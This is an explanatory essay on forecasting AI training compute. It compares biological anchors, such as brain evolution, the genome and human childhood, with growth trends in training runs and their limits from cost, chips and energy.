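Evolution didn't try every possibility either. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Trying 10^40 random sequences would be enough to find one particular stretch of about 66 letters of DNA, and the human genome has about 3 billion. Evolution succeeded because useful designs lay close to other useful designs. Baum argued that this was partly due to the organization of the genome, which developed before there were any neurons.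 If he is right, a count of computing that starts with the first nervous systems leaves out part of what made the later search possible.

It is hard to say how much weight this objection deserves. A commenter on Lin's review said the disagreement came down to intuition, and that Lin thought such a failure about 50 per cent likely and Cotra about 10 per cent. The commenter gave it 5 per cent at most, citing the progress of AI and what scientists know about the brain. General-purpose networks succeed at many tasks, which is a good reason to think that engineers don't need to include every feature of a brain. It is weaker evidence that a range chosen in advance for an evolutionary search would contain what they need.

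### Was Earth lucky?

Evolution's total would not be an upper limit if Earth had been extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. Every civilization in either universe would find that evolution had produced it, because planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have nobody on them to observe the failure. This is called an observation selection effect. Engineers in the second universe could repeat all of Earth's evolution and would almost certainly not get human-level intelligence.

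Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could easily have existed on a planet without sonar, so its presence in bats and dolphins suggests that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence on Earth is much weaker evidence that intelligence is similarly easy to evolve, because people could not have existed without it.

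How much less depends on which rule people use to reason about their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss that determines how many people God creates. Heads produces ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails produces a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone learns that their room is among the first ten. Under self-sampling, heads and tails start out equally likely. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it lands tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under self-indication,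 tails starts out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that the room is among the first ten cancels that advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

If the group is all evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling favours neither universe, because every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, someone who started out thinking the two universes equally likely would conclude that the easy one is about 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because it has about that many times as many planets with people like us. Even evidence that favoured the hard universe by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

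Self-indication therefore supports the upper limit, but few people will be happy to get such certainty about biology from the mere fact that they exist. The rule has other strange results, such as making anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between the rules, and philosophers still disagree about related cases. For example, Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that a similar selection effect, supposed to hide the risk of past catastrophes, is essentially irrelevant to estimating such risks.

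### What other clever animals can show

With self-sampling, the evidence has to come from events that didn't need to happen for people to exist. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems and learned to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, show similar abilities.

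Human observers could have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect doesn't explain why the animals evolved. They suggest that, starting from simple nervous systems, evolution can produce complex learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. This is relevant to the 10^41 FLOP total, which also starts with the first nervous systems.

All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the evidence can't rule out that neurons were very hard to evolve, or that they had some lucky feature that made larger brains possible later. Similarly, eyes developed in many lineages with very different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

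No other animal has reached human-level intelligence. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution could never extend that far, just as improving a chess program can't turn it into a general reasoner. But the lack of a second species this intelligent is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first may prevent others from evolving. Humans have driven many species to extinction and already occupy the niche of living by making tools.

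### Hard steps and the time that remains

By one estimate, the Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and would stay habitable for another 1.1 billion if only the Sun could end that. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson used such figures to study "hard steps", which are evolutionary steps that would normally take longer than the whole time a planet is habitable. The origin of life may have been one of them.

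Hanson illustrates the idea with someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails. In one successful attempt from his example, the three hardest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. These times are nearly the same because anyone who got stuck on one of those locks ran out of time. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard locks in a successful attempt. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

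The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears as early as it did on Earth is therefore:

share = (4.4 ÷ 5.5)^n

This gives 51 per cent for three hard steps, 21 per cent for seven, and about 1 per cent for twenty. A history with hundreds of hard steps would almost never leave a billion years to spare. But the formula limits only the number of steps, not their difficulty, so it doesn't rule out a few enormously hard ones.

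When the hard steps happened matters more to engineers than how many there were. Engineers already have computers, so they don't need to repeat the origin of life or of multicellular organisms. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The forecaster Ege Erdil suggests in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. His argument holds if the step became possible only once there were apes. If it was possible for any clever animal over the past few hundred million years, it could have been very unlikely and still have happened recently. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes one way this could happen. A useful but limited part of the brain evolves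 gradually alongside the rest, until a much better replacement appears by luck and natural selection builds on it.

### How much computing would make up for the luck?

Erdil tried to estimate how much computing engineers would need if Earth had been lucky. He started from Hanson's model of how civilizations spread through space, which implies that perhaps one planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that expands. Simulating 10^20 planets would raise Cotra's total to 10^61 FLOP. But the AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that one long search is much more useful than many short ones, because it can build on its earlier progress.

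In the hard-steps model, the chance of success grows with time to the power n, so raising it from 1 in 10^20 to roughly even takes a search about 10^(20/n) times as long.

| Hard steps | Extra length of search | Adjusted total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

The correction is smaller when there are more steps, because then extra time improves the chance of success much faster. Hanson estimates about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Ahuja and Schmidt summarize Erdil's adjustment as zero to six orders of magnitude, which would put the total between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. No adjustment is needed if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the past 10 million years without a hard step.

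The table probably overstates the correction for engineers, since some of the hard steps may have come before nervous systems. But the figure of one planet in 10^20 comes from a speculative model. Erdil noted that the true odds could be arbitrarily small in an infinite universe, and he was unsure whether the problem was serious.

### Counting what evolution found

Cotra's genome anchor doesn't require counting all the animals. It supposes that a transformative model could have one parameter for each byte of information in the human genome, which holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Evolution searched for large brains indirectly, through much smaller genomes that contain instructions for growing them, and engineers might do the same.

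The model would still do as much computing as a large brain, 10^16 FLOP/s, which is ten times Cotra's figure for a person. Each training example would last from one to 32 years, with a typical value of about five, because the model would have to learn abilities that evolution tested over whole generations. Cotra used trends in machine learning to estimate the number of examples. Her median total of 3 × 10^33 FLOP implies about 1.8 billion of them:

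10^16 FLOP/s × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds × 1.8 × 10^9 examples = 3 × 10^33 FLOP

That is about a thirty-millionth of the evolution anchor, but Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network of this kind. Ordinary networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, while this one would need to do millions. Researchers would have to understand how a genome produces a brain or invent something equally good. Cotra thought they would already have done so to save money if it were easy. There was also little evidence that gradient descent would work on such a compact design.

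Cotra found another reading more plausible, in which a developer could train an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks, and the size of the genome might indicate how many long tasks it would also need. She was still sceptical, because the mouse genome is about the same size as ours. If the hypothesis were right, a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing speed could learn to pick up new video games after about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That would have cost under $3 million in 2020, compared with the $200 million she estimated for an ordinary network, yet nobody had trained a model that could do this. Large models have since done it, but they had broad earlier training, so their success does little to support the genome anchor. Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10 per cent, the same as the evolution anchor.

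## How fast has training compute grown, and how long can the growth last?

Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some runs in 2026 were probably several times larger, but the companies haven't published the figures. Growth this fast is unlikely to last far into the 2030s, because the world's supply of AI chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

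### Carey's limit on cost

In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. It had doubled every 3.5 months, or grown roughly elevenfold a year. Carey then worked out how long anyone could afford to sustain that growth.

Computing was getting cheaper, but only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so developers had to pay for most of the growth by spending more. Compute was growing by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. The time for the cost of the largest run to rise tenfold is therefore:

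if prices fall tenfold in 12 years: 1 ÷ (1.03 − 1/12) = 1.05 years

if prices fall tenfold in 4 years: 1 ÷ (1.03 − 1/4) = 1.28 years

Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years. The difference comes from a footnote that uses 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, where it should use 1.03. The error changes the results by only a few months.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and that its final run cost about $3 million. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He set the US government's limit at $200 billion, or 1 per cent of national output, about the share the country spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

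At Carey's rates, costs would reach $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.5 years and $200 billion in 5 to 6. If specialized chips made computing a thousand times cheaper than the usual trend, the growth could last another three or four years, or about ten in all. Growth much beyond that would require the economy to grow tenfold every year. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to last five more years with existing hardware technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

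### What happened after 2018

The growth slowed almost immediately after OpenAI described it. The table compares estimates of the training compute used for later models with the amounts they would have used if compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months after AlphaGo Zero.

| System | Date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | If the 2018 trend had continued (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Late 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | |
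| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^28 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^31 |

GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, although it came out two and a half years later. Growth then picked up again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six times. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that training compute for notable models in general grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022.

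Much of the apparent slowdown comes from choosing AlphaGo Zero as an endpoint. From AlexNet to Grok 4, compute grew by an average of five times a year, the same as Epoch AI's figure for growth since 2020. AlphaGo Zero used about a hundred times as much compute as that trend would predict, so the average from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 was only 2.8 times a year. Self-play had let one expensive Go project use far more compute than the rest of the field.

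Carey had called his figures upper bounds and warned that growth might stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less useful than expected. Growth slowed well before cost became a limit. Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, around 170 times Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero's final run, so the price of the largest run rose tenfold every three and a half years rather than every year or so. Carey was right about the latest date the trend could end, but he couldn't tell from his argument how fast compute would grow before then.

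### How large is the largest run at the end of 2026?

Leading companies mostly keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it from the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training what he thought would be the best model in the world at its first site in Abilene, Texas. In the remarks quoted in LifeArchitect.ai's *GPT 6*, he did not say how much compute the training involved.

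The computing used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, can only be estimated roughly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s, for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their rated speed, training took between 9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip, the run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The low end of each range combines all the low guesses and the high end all the high ones, so the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

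Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by how far off it may be. "Confident" means within a factor of three either way, "Likely" within ten and "Speculative" within thirty. When a company reveals too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's scores on standard tests. This is reasonable for judging whether a model has probably crossed a legal threshold. But these figures can't be used as evidence that more compute produces better models, because Epoch AI assumes that relationship when it makes the estimates.

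If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year for the 17 months after Grok 4, it will reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Another way to guess its size is from the capacity of the biggest site. According to Epoch AI's trends page, the largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If a developer used all of it for 100 days at 30 per cent of its rated speed, the run would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This second figure is probably too high for a finished model, because the site was smaller when such a run would have had to start, and its owner needs chips for other work.

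A total between 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP is therefore a fair guess. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, that much training would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, and cheaper chips might cut the cost by around 40 per cent. Training with less precise numbers could roughly double the FLOP each chip performs, so the total could be a little higher.

### What counts as one run

Until recently, developers used nearly all of a language model's training compute for pre-training on text and about a hundredth as much for post-training, which makes the model more useful. From about September 2024, they found ways to make post-training much more effective by using reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics exercises.

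New post-training methods briefly made it possible to build a better model with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough illustration in which a developer would normally spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI seems to have done something like this with GPT-5, which very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have post-trained a larger model instead, but that would have needed more experiments and practice problems than it had time to prepare.

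Developers can't repeat this saving for long. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, if post-training started with a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

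As a result, the best model was often not the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that Grok 4 lacked other companies' improvements in training methods.

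A final training run also accounts for only a small part of a company's research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that reported their spending in stock-market filings.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
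| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. A company behind the leaders may need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has already worked. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

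These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix a fault or wait for the next test. Reinforcement learning also yields fewer FLOP per dollar than pre-training, because the model spends much of the time writing out its attempts, which uses the chips less fully.

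Synthetic data makes a model's total training compute even harder to define. If a large model generates the training text for a small one, it is unclear how much of the large model's training should count towards the small one's total. Companies also build several products from one pre-trained model, and adding up the products' totals would count the same pre-training more than once.

Which compute total to use depends on the comparison. A childhood produces one educated brain from an existing design, so the final training run is the closest equivalent. Evolution also includes all the designs that failed, so it makes more sense to count a company's experiments too. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, including them would raise the total by up to a factor of ten, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates for evolution.

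Companies also need chips for inference, which means running finished models for users. This demand competes with training. It also gives companies a reason to prefer smaller models, because a large one costs more each time somebody uses it.

### Single runs and the world's supply of chips

The computing used in single training runs has been growing faster than the total amount available. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

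Individual sites have grown somewhat faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Over a longer period, the pace was closer to that of chip sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year.

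If the computing used by the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimated that all the AI chips in use in 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Running at 30 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they could complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 1 per cent of that amount. If the share doubles every year, the largest run would need about 10 per cent of what the world's AI chips could do in 100 days in late 2028, and all of it in early 2032.

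No company could get that far, since it would have to use every AI chip in the world for a single model. Epoch AI estimated that all of OpenAI's work, including inference, used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can still increase their computing faster than the world total grows for a while, by taking a larger share of new chips. Once the leading companies hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on how many chips manufacturers can make.

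### Money, power, data and time

The cost of the largest training runs has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. This fits the fivefold annual growth in compute, because each dollar buys about 49 per cent more performance every year, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year from $500 million in mid-2025, they would reach Carey's private ceiling of $20 billion in mid-2028 and his government ceiling of $200 billion in the spring of 2030. At 2.4-fold a year, an earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, they would reach those ceilings in late 2029 and mid-2032.

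Carey's private ceiling now looks too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though only part of that would have gone into training any one model. A developer also needs far more money up front than the cost of a run suggests. The hardware in Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip supercomputer, cost about $7 billion according to Pilz and colleagues, 14 times the cost of training Grok 4. The owner can use the chips for other work afterwards, but someone has to buy them first, and that is becoming harder to fund from income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors.

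Electricity limits how many chips a site can run. Companies can build a data centre that uses a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, in about two years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. After considering other limits, it concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible.

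The largest sites that companies are now building may be too small to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute on their own. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Running for 100 days at 30 per cent of its rated speed, it could do about 10^28 FLOP, but a training run would need nearly 3 × 10^28 to stay on trend. A developer could make up the difference by training for longer, using less precise arithmetic or dividing the training among several sites. Epoch AI found that chips spread over many sites and using 10 gigawatts in total could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

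Such a run would also need an extraordinary amount of training data. Epoch AI imagined using it to train a model that applies 4 trillion parameters to each token. At about six FLOP per parameter for each token, the number of tokens would be:

5 × 10^28 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^15

That is 2,000 trillion tokens, about 200 times the size of a 10-trillion-token training set. Developers can repeat text, add images and video, or use synthetic data, but none of these is sure to be as useful as new human writing. Reinforcement learning needs less text, but people have to build enough problems and practice environments with reliable ways to score the results.

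Developers have also increased compute by training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to this. It can't go on, because a developer that starts too early is stuck with old chips while competitors wait and buy better ones. Suppose the computing speed a company can afford grows 4.5-fold a year, from a threefold rise in spending and chips that offer 49 per cent more for the money. If the company can't add chips during a run, then a run that lasts t years and has to finish on a fixed date does this much computing:

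total = S × t × 4.5^(−t)

Here S is the speed the company could afford on the finishing date, in FLOP per year. The total is greatest when t is 1 ÷ ln 4.5, or 0.66 years (about eight months). Starting earlier would give the run more time but so much less speed that the total would fall. Better training methods make waiting more attractive and shorten the best length further. Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months in its study of 2030, and thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 as runs stop getting longer. Without this lengthening, growth would fall from five times a year to about 2.9 times.

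### Projections to 2030 and beyond

The next table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 and applies different growth rates.

| What continues | Growth a year | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 | 5 times | 6 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^33 |
| The same trend without longer runs | 2.9 times | 2 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^28 | 10^31 |
| Growth in line with new chip capacity | 2.5 times | 2 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^30 |
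| Cheaper chips, with no rise in spending | 1.49 times | 9 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^28 |

For 2030, the middle rows are more believable than the first row, which gives more than three times the compute that Epoch AI judged feasible. In the middle rows, the largest training run uses between 3 × 10^28 and 6 × 10^28 FLOP, though developers could reach 10^29 or more by concentrating more of their chips on a single model.

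Projections for 2035 depend mainly on whether AI earns enough to justify the spending. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, even growth of 2.5 times a year in training compute would mean spending some $70 billion on the largest run in 2035, about 140 times what xAI spent on Grok 4. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would take almost six years to make the largest run ten times bigger.

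## Which milestones has the trend passed, and which could it still reach?

Training runs have passed the human-childhood milestone for every brain estimate up to Carey's median of 10^18 FLOP/s, though the evidence that they have passed it for the median is indirect. They have passed the AlphaGo Zero-games milestone for the lower brain estimates and will probably pass it for the median in 2027 or 2028. The brain-evolution milestone is out of reach because a full simulation would need far more energy than people could supply.

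| Milestone | Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) | First known run past it, or projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 3 × 10^13 (Moravec) | 1.7 × 10^22 | AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| Childhood | 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 5.7 × 10^23 | Megatron-Turing NLG, by October 2021 |
| Childhood | 1.2 × 10^17 (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 6.8 × 10^25 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| Childhood | 10^18 (median) | 5.7 × 10^26 | Probably Claude Mythos, 2026 |
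| Childhood | 10^25 (with metabolism) | 5.7 × 10^33 | 2043 to 2066 |
| AlphaGo Zero games | 3 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^23 | GPT-3, May 2020 |
| AlphaGo Zero games | 10^15 | 9 × 10^24 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| AlphaGo Zero games | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^27 | About 2026 |
| AlphaGo Zero games | 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 2027 or 2028 |
| AlphaGo Zero games | 10^25 | 9 × 10^34 | 2046 to 2073 |
| Evolution, Cotra | 10^4 per animal | 10^41 | Out of reach |
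| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom | 1 to 10^10 per neuron | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | Out of reach |

Some of these milestones were passed only narrowly. GPT-3 used about a sixth more compute than the lowest Go total, and if AlphaGo Zero's long run took 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, AlphaGo Zero had already passed the milestone named after it. GPT-3 used about half of a childhood's compute at Carlsmith's rate. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, used more than a full childhood's. It had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, which took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter for each token.

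The dates are much less uncertain than the totals. Moravec's estimate and the median differ by a factor of 33,000, yet training runs went from one to the other in about nine years. When compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of three in the size of a run changes the date a milestone is passed by eight months, and an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate changes it by a little over four years. Errors would matter more if growth slowed. At 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chips are getting cheaper, a factor of 1,000 would change the date by 17 years.

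### When did training pass Carey's median?

In July 2018, Carey wrote that if the trend continued, training runs would reach the median childhood figure of 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP within three and a half years, or by January 2022. The trend he used ended with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and counting from there gives a slightly earlier date, March 2021.

At the start of 2022, Megatron-Turing NLG was among the largest models announced, and it had used about 1/660 of the target compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1/27 of the target. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. It used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP according to one of Epoch AI's lists, about four-fifths of the target. Grok 4 reached about seven-eighths that July.

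Grok 4 probably didn't pass the milestone, but it may have, because estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by more than an eighth. According to Epoch AI, xAI used the equivalent of 246 million hours on a single H100 chip. At the chip's rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, that allows at most 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. To reach the median, xAI would have had to use 64 per cent of the rated speed, and people estimating the compute of large training runs more often assume 30 or 40 per cent. Less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform about twice as fast, would have made the median easier to reach.

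Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, is a better candidate. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of computing that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* got a similar figure by supposing that a leading company could give 300 megawatts of chips to one run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, which can do 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40 per cent of that speed gives:

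4 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds = 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

With 16-bit arithmetic the total would be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, still just above the median. Both figures depend on guesses about how Anthropic divides its chips between training and other work.

There was enough hardware by then. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest site could do that many runs in a month. Twenty runs come to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site could have reached Carey's median in about six weeks.

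OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably passed it too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for its largest training run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Grace Blackwell chips, each rated at roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 30 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would take 88 days to do 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Large runs ordinarily last about that long, but nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that Astra passed the milestone without knowing how long its run lasted.

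So the median milestone arrived about four years late. The Hodgkin-Huxley version, 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is easier to date. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra got fairly close in December 2023 with an estimated 5 × 10^25. GPT-4.5 is borderline, because Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP while an estimate from its chips and training time starts at 9 × 10^25. The date is the same either way, since Grok 3 appeared that same month and used nearly seven times the required amount. On the old trend, this version was due in early 2021, so it was also four years late.

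### Projecting the next crossings

If growth stays steady, the time until a crossing is:

years remaining = log(target ÷ current compute) ÷ log(growth per year)

For example, at 3.6-fold growth a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, growing by 14 orders of magnitude takes about 25 years (14 ÷ 0.556).

Under the median brain estimate, the AlphaGo Zero-games milestone requires 9 × 10^27 FLOP, 18 times as much as was used to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it will reach the milestone in the spring of 2027. If it grows only as fast as sales of AI chips, 2.5-fold a year, it will reach it in the autumn of 2028. The trend Carey described would have reached the milestone in March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used about a 430th of the compute required.

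Plans for new hardware point to the later part of that range. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI next plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If these were as fast as the ones that trained Astra and ran at 30 per cent of their rated speed, they would do about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, less than a third of the milestone. But Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be enough to reach the milestone in two months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028, more than twice the milestone.

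Other developers tend to follow the leader within a few years. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. If that is roughly right, large models will soon routinely use as much compute as it would take to simulate a brain through childhood with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

### The energy cost of re-running evolution

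For Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, the formula gives 2046 at fivefold annual growth and 2061 at 2.5-fold annual growth. Neither date is believable, because the formula leaves out the energy the computing would use.

Grok 4 provides a measure of what current chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.1 × 10^15 joules. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The electricity works out at about 1,260 watts for each H100, well above the 700 watts the chip itself draws, so the estimate appears to include cooling and other equipment. Re-running evolution at this efficiency would take:

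10^41 FLOP ÷ 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule = 2.2 × 10^29 joules

The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. At Grok 4's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 56,000 years of that sunlight. The earlier figure of 250,000 years assumed less efficient chips. Even the lowest total from recent counts of animals, 3 × 10^39 FLOP, would take about 1,700 years of sunlight. Grok 4's training cost $490 million, and at the same price per FLOP, 10^41 FLOP would cost about $10^23, close to a billion years of the world's present economic output.

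More efficient chips would help, but not nearly enough. The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers imply that FLOP per joule rises by about 26 per cent a year. Another 25 years at that rate would make chips about 320 times as efficient, but the simulation would still use as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in about 170 years.

The efficiency required depends on how much energy people could give to the project.

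| Case | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Grok 4's training | 4.5 × 10^11 |
| Human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts | 5 × 10^13 |
| Required to re-run evolution on one year of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 2.5 × 10^16 |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature, with eight bits erased per FLOP | 4 × 10^19 |
| Required to re-run evolution in one year at a 10-gigawatt site | 3 × 10^23 |

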